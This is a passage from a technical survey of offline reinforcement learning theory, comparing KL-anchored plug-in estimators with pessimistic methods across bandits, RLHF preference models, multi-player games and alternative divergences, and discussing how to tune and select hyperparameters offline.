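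The two averages are over different policies, and coverage connects them. When true and estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, no π_t takes an action more than exp(η) times as often as the reference does. Suppose the reference in turn takes no action more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. Then

regularised suboptimality ≤ (η/2) · exp(η) · κ · (average squared error on the data).

If the reference is the behaviour policy, κ is 1. In the three-action example the average squared error is about 0.00125, so at η = 2 the bound is 0.009. With a uniform reference, κ is 67 and the bound is 0.62. The actual loss also rises, from 0.0014 to 0.057, because the KL term no longer keeps the probability of action C low. The argument therefore replaces the penalty with a requirement that the data cover the reference.

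### Greedy estimation from preferences

According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026), the first 1/n bound for offline learning with a KL anchor required all-policy coverage, and a second analysis reduced this to single-policy coverage by adding pessimism.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) then removed the pessimism. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes language models on records of which of two responses to a prompt a person preferred. The reference policy is usually the model before this fine-tuning.

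Their simpler result uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward R between 0 and 1. The probability that a person prefers response a₁ to a₂ is

exp(R(a₁)) / ( exp(R(a₁)) + exp(R(a₂)) ).

The learner chooses the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, then outputs the anchored optimum for that function. Wu and colleagues call this "greedy sampling", although the policy is random and doesn't always pick the response with the highest estimated reward. Preferences give information only about differences between rewards, but this is enough because the anchored optimum also depends only on differences.

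Suppose the true reward function is among M candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regularised suboptimality is at most ε if the number of comparisons is at least

6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(M/δ) / ε.

Here C is a coverage coefficient for pairs of responses. It compares the probability that two independent draws from the reference produce a given pair to the product of the two responses' frequencies in the data. The required number of comparisons grows as 1/ε, which is equivalent to the 1/n rate.

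Wu and colleagues call their assumption single-policy coverage. The term usually means that the data cover the best policy, but here the data must cover the reference policy. The difference is small when KL regularisation is strong, because the optimal regularised policy then stays close to the reference policy.

The second result does not assume a hidden reward. It uses a general preference model, which gives a separate probability for each pair of responses and so can represent cycles in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No response in such a cycle is best, so the learner looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game between two imaginary players. Each player proposes a response and wants people to prefer its own, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In this game both players use the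 same policy at equilibrium, which is the reference multiplied by an exponential of η times each response's probability of winning.

The required number of comparisons again grows as 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in earlier work on this model. But the factor 6η · exp(2η + 1) becomes 8η(exp(2η) + 4η² · exp(8η)), which is about 800 times larger at η = 1. The larger exponent comes from the opponent, whose policy also depends on the estimated preferences. Wu and colleagues leave open whether these exponential factors are necessary.

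The paper's experiments are online simulations, so they do not test its offline results. They compare the plug-in estimator with optimistic methods, using six actions, five-dimensional prompts and responses, and five repetitions. At η = 1 the two performed similarly, although the plug-in estimator's total loss was slightly higher. The simulations include no language model or pessimistic learner. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) lists the work as a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

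### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Zhang and colleagues study the one-step version, with an unknown payoff between −1 and 1 and KL regularisation towards a reference policy for each player. The payoff could be how often people prefer one language model's response to another's. They measure failure by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply to the other's current strategy, which is zero only at the Nash equilibrium.

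The algorithm fits the payoff function by least squares and computes the exact equilibrium of the fitted game. It assumes that the true payoff function is among the candidates and that the data have unilateral coverage, meaning that they cover every pair of policies in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays any policy. The coverage requirement is strict because confirming that a policy is safe from exploitation requires knowing how well every reply to it would do. Earlier work had shown that some condition of this kind is necessary for offline zero-sum games.

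The quadratic argument needs an extra step here because each player's best policy depends on the opponent's, and the learner estimates both. Zhang and colleagues show that the learned policies stay close to the true equilibrium. Any error in the estimated payoff raises one player's estimate by as much as it lowers the other's, so when they add the two players' conditions, the terms in which both players deviate from the equilibrium cancel. In the remaining errors, at least one player is at the equilibrium. Unilateral coverage controls these errors, so the data need not cover the learned policies.

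The resulting bound on the duality gap is of order

(η + η³) · C · log(M/δ) / n,

where C now measures unilateral coverage and M is the number of candidate payoff functions. Unlike the preference results, it has no exponential factor, because the assumption already covers play around the equilibrium and the proof need not start from the reference. The constants are still considerable. For one player's half of the gap, the proof gives (2η + 10η³) times the average squared error. At η = 2, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.84, compared with 0.01 in the problem with one learner. At η = 0.5 the bound is about 0.02.

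Zhang and colleagues compare this rate with the 1/√n that an earlier pessimistic method achieved under unilateral coverage. With a single learner, pessimism combined with a KL anchor also reaches 1/n, so the comparison doesn't show that pessimism itself slows learning. They also say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first guarantee without pessimism for games with a KL anchor. Wu and colleagues' general preference result already covered one such game, in which the two players are interchangeable. The newer theorem allows asymmetric payoffs and avoids the exponential factor.

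Finding an exact equilibrium can take a lot of computation, so the paper also analyses self-play. Both players start at the reference. In every round, each player shifts towards actions that do well against the opponent's current policy in the fitted game, while the anchor pulls it back towards the reference. After T rounds, the bound has an additional term of order η/√T. For this term to shrink as fast as 1/n, T must grow as n², which for 10,000 records means on the order of 100 million rounds. These rounds need no new data, and fewer may be enough in practice, but the main text has no experiments that show how many.

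### General-sum games

In a general-sum game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests may partly agree. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covers one-step games with m players and rewards between 0 and 1. It gives two algorithms, each for a different kind of equilibrium.

The first, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), estimates each player's reward function by least squares and then finds an exact Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. Its total exploitability, meaning the sum of what each player could gain by changing its policy alone, is at most of order

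m · η · exp(ηm) · C · log(M/δ) / n.

This follows almost directly from the quadratic argument. With every other player's learned policy fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary anchored problem with one learner. Its policy is exactly optimal for its estimated rewards, so its loss is at most η/2 times the square of the largest error in those rewards, averaged over what the others do. Chen and Zhang describe this as a cancellation between the error in the value of the player's current policy and the error in the value of its best reply. The cancellation requires the players to randomise independently, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, but their interests need not be opposed.

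The factor exp(ηm) comes from Chen and Zhang's coverage condition. Unilateral coverage is normally defined around the equilibrium, which the learner is trying to find, so nobody can check beforehand whether a dataset satisfies it. Chen and Zhang instead use reference-anchored coverage, which they take from their related work on another class of games. It requires the data to cover every joint policy in which one player follows any policy and the others follow the reference. Since the reference is known, a user can estimate the coefficient C from the data. But the learned opponents don't follow the reference exactly, and each can take an action up to exp(η) times as often as the reference does. Multiplying these factors over the opponents gives exp(η(m − 1)), which the paper rounds up to exp(ηm). At η = 1, exp(ηm) is about 7 for two players and 22,000 for ten.

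The condition requires much less than coverage of every joint policy. Suppose five players have ten actions each, and each player's reference policy nearly always takes one particular action. There are 100,000 joint actions, but the data mainly have to cover 46 of them: the usual one and the 45 in which a single player takes a different action.

The condition is still strong for each player separately, because the player who departs from the reference may take any action. With only one player, it becomes all-policy coverage, for which the three-action dataset has a coefficient of 200. The preference result of Wu and colleagues is less demanding in this respect, because it requires coverage only of the reference.

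GANE also has to find a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, which may be impractical. The problem is PPAD-complete, a class for which no efficient algorithm is known. Chen and Zhang therefore give a second algorithm for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which lets players coordinate through a shared signal, as two drivers at a crossing do with a traffic light. The drivers are in a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither would gain by deciding, before seeing the light, to ignore it.

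The second algorithm, General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD), repeats the estimated game for T rounds. Each player starts with the reference policy. After every round, the player sets each action's probability in proportion to its reference probability times the exponential of η times the action's average estimated reward so far. The final policy picks one of the T rounds at random as the shared signal, and every player uses its policy from that round.

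GAMD is much easier to compute, but its statistical error shrinks only as 1/√n. The errors no longer cancel, because the value of the coordinated policy and the value of leaving it are averages over different combinations of actions. An error that is large for one set of combinations and small for the other remains in full, not squared. The bound is of order

m · η · log T / T + m · √( exp(ηm) · C · log(M/δ) / n ),

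plus a smaller term of order 1/n. About √n rounds are enough to keep the first term from dominating. The 1/√n rate matches the one that Chen and Zhang report for earlier pessimistic methods, so the benefit here is a simpler algorithm, not faster learning.

Claire Chen and Yuheng Zhang co-wrote both game papers, which appeared as preprints in April and May 2026. Chen and Zhang report no experiments with either algorithm.

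### The objections to manual penalties

All three papers argue that explicit penalties are difficult to use. Wu and colleagues say that computing confidence bounds, or optimising over all the functions that fit the data, is typically infeasible outside tabular and linear models. They had a similar problem with an earlier optimistic method, which chose its second response by maximising an uncertainty measure. The maximisation was so hard to implement that they replaced it with a tournament among sampled responses. Zhang and colleagues say that penalties make algorithms more complicated and need careful tuning. Chen and Zhang add that in games with many players, the learner needs an uncertainty estimate for combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

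These objections are strongest for large function classes and many players. In a table, computing the penalty takes one square root per action, and the pessimistic algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse only subtracts it before computing the same anchored optimum. None of the three papers measures how much tuning or computation an offline learner saves by omitting the penalty, and their theorems take η as given.

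## What pessimism still adds under KL regularisation

The proofs without pessimism show that an anchored learner can reach a 1/n rate, but the constant in front of 1/n can be very large. In the preference results of Wu and colleagues, it grows exponentially with η. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 add the confidence penalty back and examine how much it improves on the KL anchor alone.

### KL-PCB

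Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, add one step to the plug-in estimator. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, is for one-step problems in which the reference policy produced the data. It estimates the rewards by least squares, subtracts a penalty b(a) from each estimate r̂(a), and applies the usual KL formula to the result:

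π̂(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( η ( r̂(a) − b(a) ) ).

In the tabular case, the penalty can shrink as 1/√N(a), like the lower confidence bounds described earlier. For a general class of reward functions, it depends on how much two candidate functions can differ on an action when they nearly match on the data. With linear rewards, the penalty has the same form as in pessimistic value iteration.

For the three-action dataset, with the same Hoeffding penalties as before, the regularised suboptimality is as follows.

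| η | Plug-in estimator | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.0016 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |

At η = 2 the anchor prevents most of the loss, and the penalty reduces it only slightly further. At η = 50 the anchor is too weak to keep the learner away from C, and the penalty prevents nearly all of the loss. The penalty helps here because C's five records happen to overstate its value. If C's true value were 0.90, the plug-in estimator would lose 0.0025 at η = 10 and the pessimistic learner would lose 0.011.

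### Why covering one policy is enough

Write Δ(a) for the value the learner uses, penalty included, minus the true reward. The policies π_t between π* and π̂ are those of the earlier proof, with Δ as the error. Zhao and colleagues start from the inequality

regularised suboptimality ≤ η · E_π_t[Δ²], for some t between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows which t applies. The first 1/n analysis, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), used no penalty, so it required the data to cover every π_t that could arise.

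Pessimism removes the unknown policy from the bound. The average of Δ² under π_t changes with t at the rate

η · Cov_t(Δ², Δ),

where Cov_t is the covariance over the actions that π_t takes. If the penalty is large enough, Δ is never positive, so Δ² falls whenever Δ rises and the covariance cannot be positive. The average is then largest at t = 0, which gives

regularised suboptimality ≤ η · E_π*[Δ²].

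Only π* appears on the right, so the data need to cover only π*.

An error in an action's estimated value changes how often the policy takes that action, so overestimates get more weight in the average error and underestimates get less. In the three-action example at η = 10, π* takes C about 0.03 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, C's value is overestimated and the plug-in policy takes C 3.7 per cent of the time, which gives C more than a hundred times as much weight in the average error. With the penalty, the estimate of C's value is 0.14 too low, and C's probability drops to 0.01 per cent.

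For accuracy ε on the regularised objective, KL-PCB needs a number of records of order η/ε, multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover π* and by the logarithm of the size of the function class. Zhao and colleagues also prove that every offline algorithm needs, on some problem, at least about

C · min( η/ε, 1/ε² )

records, times a similar logarithm, where C is the coverage coefficient of π*. *Sharp Analysis* has a scheme for online learning that collects data in two stages, and there coverage adds a fixed cost that does not grow as ε shrinks. Offline, poor coverage multiplies the whole requirement.

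### Fast and slow rates

The minimum in that lower bound suggests that the 1/n rate holds only when the anchor is strong enough. Ji and colleagues work out both cases for tables with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, they show that KL-PCB's loss is of order

min( ηSAC/n, √(SAC/n) ).

The two expressions are equal when η = √(n/(SAC)). Below that value the loss falls as 1/n, and above it as 1/√n, the ordinary rate for plain reward. In the three-action dataset SAC is about 3.3, so if constants and logarithms are ignored, the switch comes at an η of about 17 with 1,000 records and about 170 with 100,000. For any fixed η, the loss therefore falls as 1/n once there is enough data.

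An inequality from Liu shows where the two rates come from. Let Z be the total amount by which the pessimistic values fall short of their exact backups along one path. Then

regularised suboptimality ≤ 2 · E_π*[ min( ηZ², Z ) ].

In a one-step problem, Z is typically of order 1/√n. If Z is small compared with 1/η, the squared term is smaller than the linear term and the loss falls as 1/n. If η is so large that Z exceeds 1/η, the linear term is smaller.

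Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both expressions up to logarithms, and each bound needs a different kind of hard problem. Under a strong anchor, π* spreads over many actions, so the learner must estimate all their rewards. With A equally common actions, each has about n/A records, too few to detect reward differences of order √(A/n). Mistakes about many actions then add up to a loss of order ηA/n.

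When the anchor is weak, the hard problems have several equally good actions. A learner that maximises reward alone could pick any one of them, but the anchored optimum spreads its probability over all of them, however large η is. If a third of the actions are tied for best and the reference is uniform, C is only 3, but each action has 1/A of the data and the loss is of order √(A/n). This is why the rate depends on the number of actions as well as on C.

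These lower bounds show that no algorithm can beat KL-PCB by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, but they don't show that the plug-in estimator does worse. Ji and colleagues list the rate for Wu and colleagues' plug-in estimator as η · exp(η)/n, times the logarithm of the class size. C never exceeds exp(η), so the two bounds differ most when the reference covers π* well. In the three-action example at η = 10, C is at most 1.11, while exp(η) is about 22,000. The plug-in estimator's actual loss there was only about nine times the pessimistic learner's, which suggests that the exponential bound is very loose on easy problems.

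### Q-learning with and without a penalty

Hao and colleagues make a direct comparison in problems with H steps. They analyse two versions of Q-learning that read the recorded sequences one at a time and update an estimate only when its state-action pair appears. KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) uses no pessimism. At the n-th visit to a pair it computes

Q ← (1 − αₙ)Q + αₙ( r + V(s′) ), with αₙ = (H + 1)/(H + n),

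where the value of the next state is the anchored version of a maximum:

V(s) = (1/η) · log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( ηQ(s,a) ).

The pessimistic version, KLPQ, makes two changes. It subtracts from the target a penalty that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. It also starts every estimate at zero and never lets one decrease, so a later, lower target cannot undo earlier progress.

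With n recorded sequences, the bounds on the regularised suboptimality are, up to logarithms,

KLQ: η · exp( ηH(H + 1) ) · H⁷SAC/n,

KLPQ: η · H⁶SAC/n.

Both fall as 1/n. But at η = 1 and H = 5, the exponential factor in the first is exp(30), or about 10¹³. Doubling the horizon raises it to about 10⁴⁸.

The factor comes from comparing π* with the learned policy at every step. When L steps are left, Hao and colleagues let the two policies' probabilities differ by a factor of up to exp(2ηL). Multiplying these factors over L = 1, 2, …, H gives exp(ηH(H + 1)). Part of this product enters when the proof carries errors from later steps back to earlier ones, and the rest enters when it converts errors in Q into a loss for the policy.

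Pessimism avoids both costs. The anchored maximum is a convex function of the Q-values, and its slope at the true values is π*. If every estimate is too low, convexity gives

0 ≤ V*(s) − V(s) ≤ E_π*[ Q*(s,a) − Q(s,a) ],

so the error in a state's value is at most the average error over the actions that π* takes. Without pessimism, V(s) can also be too high because of an action that π* hardly ever takes, as with C. That average would barely register such an error, and the proof has to add a factor to allow for it. Keeping the estimates from decreasing saves one further power of H, because the final error is then no larger than the average error during training.

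Making η proportional to 1/H² can keep KLQ's factor small. At H = 5 and η = 1/30, the factor is only e, about 2.7. But with Q-values between 0 and 5, this η also prevents any action from becoming more than 1.18 times as likely as under the reference policy. Hao and colleagues point out that in such a case the reference policy may already meet the accuracy target without any data.

Both results are upper bounds. The factor of 10¹³ comes from one proof for KLQ, and a better proof might give a much smaller factor. Hao and colleagues give no lower bound, so their comparison does not establish that KLQ requires more data than KLPQ. The improved bound removes only the explicit exponential, since C depends on η too.

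### Random transitions

Liu gives lower bounds for problems with many steps, using the discounted setting, where the effective horizon H is 1/(1 − γ). If state-action pairs come independently from a fixed distribution, every algorithm needs, on some problem, at least about

SA · C · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, 1/η) )

records. With H = 1 this has the same two regimes as the result of Ji and colleagues. Pessimistic soft value iteration (PSVI), which combines the anchored maximum with the Bernstein penalty and floor described earlier, matches the bound up to logarithms when η is at most about 0.7/H. In that range no action becomes more than about twice as likely as under the reference. For larger η, Liu proves a rate with H⁴, or H³ once every relevant pair has enough records.

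Liu also examines how well data from the reference policy cover π*. In a problem with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps, π* can make no sequence more than exp(ηH) times as likely as the reference does. Random transitions break this rule, and the ratio can be unbounded. Multiplying the largest possible ratio at every step, as Hao and colleagues do, gives a safe but very large number. Liu instead bounds the probability of a whole path. If π* produces some event with probability p, the reference produces it with probability at least

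exp(−2.75ηH) · p^(1 + 6ηH).

For example, with ηH = 0.1, an event that occurs on 1 per cent of π*'s paths occurs on at least 0.05 per cent of the reference's paths. PSVI can therefore learn from reference data without a separate coverage assumption, and for η up to 0.7/H the amount of data it needs grows only as a power of 1/ε. The result suggests that at least part of the exponential factor in earlier proofs comes from the method of proof. But it covers a pessimistic algorithm, so it doesn't show what happens without the penalty.

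### A problem on which the plug-in estimator fails

Liu proves that, under a weak anchor, the plug-in estimator can fail where PSVI does not. In the example, the learner makes a single decision and then stays forever in either a good state, with reward 1 per step, or a bad state, with reward 0. The main action leads to the good state with probability ¾, and each of m rare actions leads there with probability ½. The reference policy takes the main action with probability ½ and each rare action with probability 1/(2m).

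Suppose m is about n/H, so that the data contain very few trials of each rare action. Many rare actions will have exactly one record, and about half of those records will show a move to the good state. The plug-in estimate of the success probability is 1 for the actions with these successful records. If the anchor is weak, the learned policy puts at least half its probability on them, although the main action is better.

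For example, with H = 100 and 200,000 records, there are 2,000 rare actions, and the theorem applies to every η above about 0.36. The plug-in estimator's average loss is at least 8.9, on a problem where the best regularised score is between 72 and 75. Because the values here range from 0 to 99, even an η of 0.36 lets the anchor allow probability ratios of up to exp(35).

PSVI avoids the trap because it penalises an action with one record by more than the whole range of values, which cuts the action's estimate to zero. The main action has about 1,000 records, and its penalty shrinks as the data grow. Liu shows that PSVI's loss on these problems tends to zero as n increases with H fixed.

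The data cover π* well throughout, so this failure occurs even under single-policy coverage. However, it depends on the number of rare actions growing with the dataset. If the set of actions were fixed, the dataset would eventually contain enough records of each for the plug-in estimator to work. Rashidinejad and colleagues' result about greedy learning without an anchor has the same limitation.

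Nothing comparable exists for a strong anchor, and Liu states that it is unknown whether pessimism is needed there. In Liu's simulations at η = 1/(8H), the plug-in estimator lost less than PSVI with either of two penalties. The data in those simulations contained many records of the important states, and Liu warns that the results are not evidence on whether pessimism is needed. They do show that a penalty can worsen performance when the data are already adequate.

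### When the goal is plain reward

All these theorems measure loss on reward minus the KL penalty, but a user often wants reward alone. The conversion below follows from the definitions by simple arithmetic and is not a theorem from any of the papers.

Let π_c be a policy that the learner should match, and let K be its KL divergence from the reference. Write R(π) for the expected reward of π, and suppose the learned policy π̂ has a regularised suboptimality of at most ε. Its own KL penalty is never negative, and π_c scores no higher than π* on the regularised objective, so

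R(π̂) ≥ R(π̂) − KL(π̂ from π_ref)/η ≥ R(π_c) − K/η − ε.

The shortfall in plain reward is therefore at most K/η + ε. To guarantee a shortfall of at most e, a natural choice is to give half to each term, with η = 2K/e and ε = e/2. The fast rate requires a number of records proportional to η/ε, which is now

(2K/e) / (e/2) = 4K/e².

Higher accuracy requires weaker KL regularisation, which cancels the advantage of the fast rate. The sample requirement is therefore 1/e² again, as in ordinary offline learning.

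Suppose π_c always takes an action that the reference takes 10 per cent of the time, so that K = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and e is 0.1. Then η is 46. A factor of exp(η) multiplies a bound by about 10²⁰, while KL-PCB requires about 920 times SAC records, before constants and logarithms. With that many records, the switch to the slow rate in the regimes of Ji and colleagues comes at an η of about 30, so 46 is slightly beyond it.

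The factor of 10²⁰ can greatly overstate the difficulty. No policy can take an action with probability above 1, so an action with a 10 per cent share can become at most ten times as likely, whatever η is. If every action has a share of at least 10 per cent, the proof could use a factor of 10 instead of exp(η). The exponential matters when some actions are extremely rare. Without pessimism, the quadratic argument works only if the anchor is strong or the data cover every action.

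The same arithmetic makes Liu's example more relevant. The policy that always takes the main action has a KL divergence of ln 2 from the reference policy. With H = 100, coming within 3.9 of that policy's unregularised reward (about 4 per cent of the range of values) requires an η of about 0.36, where the theorem already guarantees that the plug-in estimator fails.

### Forward KL

Everything so far uses KL(π from π_ref), often called reverse KL. Forward KL exchanges the two policies and averages over the reference's actions:

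Σ π_ref(a) · log( π_ref(a)/π(a) ).

This penalty is infinite if π abandons an action that the reference takes, but it is much more lenient about making a rare action common. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, give its optimum as

π*(a) = π_ref(a) / ( η(λ − r(a)) ),

where the constant λ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

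Under forward KL, the plug-in policy in the three-action example takes C 0.8 per cent of the time at η = 2, about the same as under reverse KL. At η = 10 it takes C 51 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent under reverse KL. The Hoeffding penalties reduce C's share at η = 10 to 0.1 per cent. Forward KL also stays finite when π takes an action that the reference never takes, so an unrestricted learner could choose actions with no records.

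The earlier proof for KL-PCB doesn't carry over to forward KL. The bound still involves an intermediate policy, but pessimism no longer guarantees that the bound is largest at π*. The 2026 paper uses pessimism in another way, through the inequality

z − log(1 + z) ≤ z²/2, which holds for z ≥ 0.

Here z is proportional to how far the learner underestimates an action. An overestimate would make z negative, and the left side grows without limit as z approaches −1. With pessimism, the proof gives

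loss ≤ 2ηC² · (average squared error on the data).

The resulting algorithm, FKL-PCB, needs about ηC²SA/ε records. The paper's lower bound for any algorithm is about ηSA/ε, so FKL-PCB has the right dependence on ε, but its factor of C² may be too large. As with reverse KL, the slow rate returns when regularisation is weak. No result here shows that a plug-in estimator must fail under forward KL, although the three-action example suggests that the anchor alone gives less protection.

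### Divergences that need no penalty

Some other divergences give a 1/n rate without pessimism or any condition on coverage. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper considers penalties of the form

D_f = Σ π_ref(a) · f( π(a)/π_ref(a) ),

where the function f is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative never falls below some α > 0. Reverse KL uses f(x) = x log x, whose second derivative is 1/x. It becomes very flat when π takes an action far more often than the reference does. Chi-squared divergence uses f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, whose second derivative is always 1.

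The curvature determines how strongly the policy reacts to an error. Under KL, a small increase in an action's estimated reward raises its probability in proportion to η times its current probability, which may already be too high. Under a strongly convex penalty, the reaction is at most about η/α times the reference probability. Because the reference produced the data, the proof can bound the loss by

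(η/α) · (average squared error on the data),

with no coverage coefficient. The number of records needed is of order η/(αε), times the logarithm of the class size, and Zhao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound.

In the three-action example at η = 50, the chi-squared plug-in policy takes C about 6 per cent of the time and the KL version 99 per cent. The chi-squared policy loses 0.02 and the KL policy 0.40, each measured on its own regularised objective. Zhao and colleagues' simulations of linear rewards agree with the theory. The loss under KL regularisation depended on how well the reference covered π*, while under chi-squared regularisation the curves for different references nearly coincided once the samples were large.

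This independence from coverage holds only for the regularised objective. The conversion to plain reward works as before, with the comparator's chi-squared penalty in place of K. If the comparator always takes an action that makes up a share p of the data, that penalty is (1/p − 1)/2, compared with ln(1/p) for KL. At p = 0.1 the two are 4.5 and 2.3, but at p = 0.001 they are about 500 and 6.9. The required number of records therefore grows roughly as 1/p, as it does with a single-policy coverage coefficient, but has no exponential factor.

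In a one-step tabular problem with the behaviour policy as the reference, this chi-squared objective is the same one conservative Q-learning maximises, although Zhao and colleagues describe their method as free of pessimism.

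## What each method costs to tune

Each method described so far has at least one number that the user must choose, such as the multiplier on a confidence penalty, α in conservative Q-learning (CQL), or η in a KL anchor. The theorems either assume the number is already chosen or give a value too cautious to use. In most of machine learning, users try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. Offline reinforcement learning has no such score, because a new policy's return depends on actions that the data may not contain.

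### Why held-out data give no score

*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem with supervised learning, where the held-out records include the right answers. In offline reinforcement learning, held-out decisions show only how closely a policy imitates whoever made them, and a good policy should sometimes choose differently. The training loss can't be used to choose α and η either, because both are part of its definition.

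A user could instead compare the policies' estimated values, but this favours the settings that overestimate most. In the three-action example, action C has five records whose rewards are high by chance, but its true value is only 0.30.

| η | Estimated from the data | True |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.605 | 0.586 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 0.302 |

η = 50 has the highest estimate but is the worst of the three. Holding back 200 of the 1,000 records would not help much, because the held-out set would contain one record of C on average, and four of C's five records show a success.

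Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy produced. Reweighting whole recorded sequences gives very noisy estimates over long horizons, and fitting a value function or a model can repeat the error the user is trying to detect. Kumar and colleagues cite two benchmark studies in which no off-policy evaluation method worked consistently across realistic tasks and datasets.

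The user can also run the candidates in the real environment. This gives unbiased scores, but it requires the interaction that offline learning is supposed to avoid, and often a lot of it. A user needs nearly 400 episodes of each policy to distinguish one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 50 per cent, at a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

### The settings of each family

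| Method | Main settings | What shifts their best values |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence penalty | Multiplier | Accuracy of the uncertainty estimate |
| Ensemble | Number of networks, strength of any term that keeps them different | How much the networks disagree on unfamiliar actions |
| CQL | α, or a threshold that controls it; number of sampled actions | Reward scale, number of records, share of poor data |
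| KL or distance anchor | η, behaviour model, place of the penalty | Reward scale, horizon, number of records, quality of the behaviour policy |
| Weighted regression | η, cap on the weights | The same as for an anchor |

Adjusting pessimism through ensemble size takes a lot of compute, because the lowest estimate falls slowly as networks are added. Most methods therefore use two networks. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) subtracts β times half the absolute difference between two Q-networks' estimates from their average, and sets β = 1 in every environment. This gives exactly the lower of the two estimates, which many algorithms already use. The method runs on top of algorithms such as TD3+BC that already keep the policy close to the data, so its results don't show that a fixed β is enough by itself.

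CQL has a Lagrangian version that adjusts α during training. The user sets a threshold instead of α, and α rises as long as the average Q-value under μ exceeds the average on the data by more than this threshold. In the three-action example, if μ always takes C, the gap starts at about 0.20. A threshold of 0.1 leaves C with a value of about 0.70, so the learner still chooses C. A overtakes C only if the threshold is below 0.005, so the user has to choose the threshold as carefully as α.

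When actions are continuous, the number of actions CQL samples for its penalty matters. If the overestimated actions fill 1 per cent of the action space, ten random samples include at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time. CQL also samples from the current policy, which tends to move towards these actions. Drawing more samples still makes the penalty less noisy, but it takes more computation.

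A behaviour model is easier to tune than the other settings. Fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, so the user can compare models by the probability they assign to held-out actions, without running anything in the environment. This comparison doesn't work for choosing η, because the policy that best predicts the held-out actions is the one that copies the data.

### Multiplying the rewards by ten

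The scale of the rewards is often arbitrary, since the best policy is the same whether a success earns 1 point or 10. But some methods have settings that depend on the scale.

With rewards ten times as large, the observed means in the three-action example are 6, 5.5 and 8. If μ always takes C, CQL gives C a value of 8 − 199α and A a value of 6 + α. These are equal at a critical α of 0.01, compared with 0.001 on the original scale. In the log-sum-exp version, the critical α rises from about 0.003 to about 0.026. The increase is slightly less than tenfold because μ puts more weight on C when the Q-values are larger.

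An anchored policy depends on the rewards only through the product η · r(a), so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten. At η = 2, either change raises C's probability from 0.8 to 23 per cent. A longer horizon has a similar effect when the anchor acts on Q-values, because it makes them larger.

Confidence penalties are less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. The Hoeffding penalty is proportional to the range of the rewards, and disagreement between Q-networks grows with the Q-values, so the same multiplier leads to the same choice when the rewards are rescaled. This doesn't hold for a penalty that isn't in units of reward.

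Users can correct for scale by dividing the Q-values by their average size, as TD3+BC does, or by fixing the KL divergence and letting η adjust to meet it. In the three-action example, a divergence of 0.05 gives the same policy on both scales, with η = 10 on the original and η = 1 on the larger one. However, a limit that works well for one dataset may work poorly for another. In the earlier example with actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, a limit of 0.05 lets the policy take the better action only 21 per cent of the time.

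### Ranking policies with a second critic

An early large study of offline selection came from DeepMind. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each of a set of simulated control tasks. The tasks included moving blocks with a robot arm and steering a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom from camera images. The policies differed in network size, learning rate, training time and algorithm:

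- Behaviour cloning (64 policies) copies the recorded actions.
- Critic-regularised regression, or CRR (128 policies), copies them too but gives more weight to those with high estimated values.
- D4PG (64 policies) is a relative of DDPG that maximises the critic's estimate with no penalty for leaving the data.

The researchers ranked the policies by estimated value in the starting states, then ran each policy for 100 episodes to get its actual value. The estimates came from two sources, the critic from training and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which holds the finished policy fixed and trains a new critic with the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

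The training critics overestimated nearly every policy, and D4PG's the most. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG looked like the best algorithm but was the worst. FQE reduced the overestimates. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks, and the best of the five top-ranked policies was often almost as good as the best policy overall. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low for D4PG and for all three algorithms together.

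These results support anchoring on practical grounds. If a policy stays close to the data, the data contain more evidence about how well it will perform, so its settings are easier to choose. But the study compared anchored methods only with methods that had no protection. It included neither CQL nor a lower confidence bound, and it tried only two strengths of CRR's weighting.

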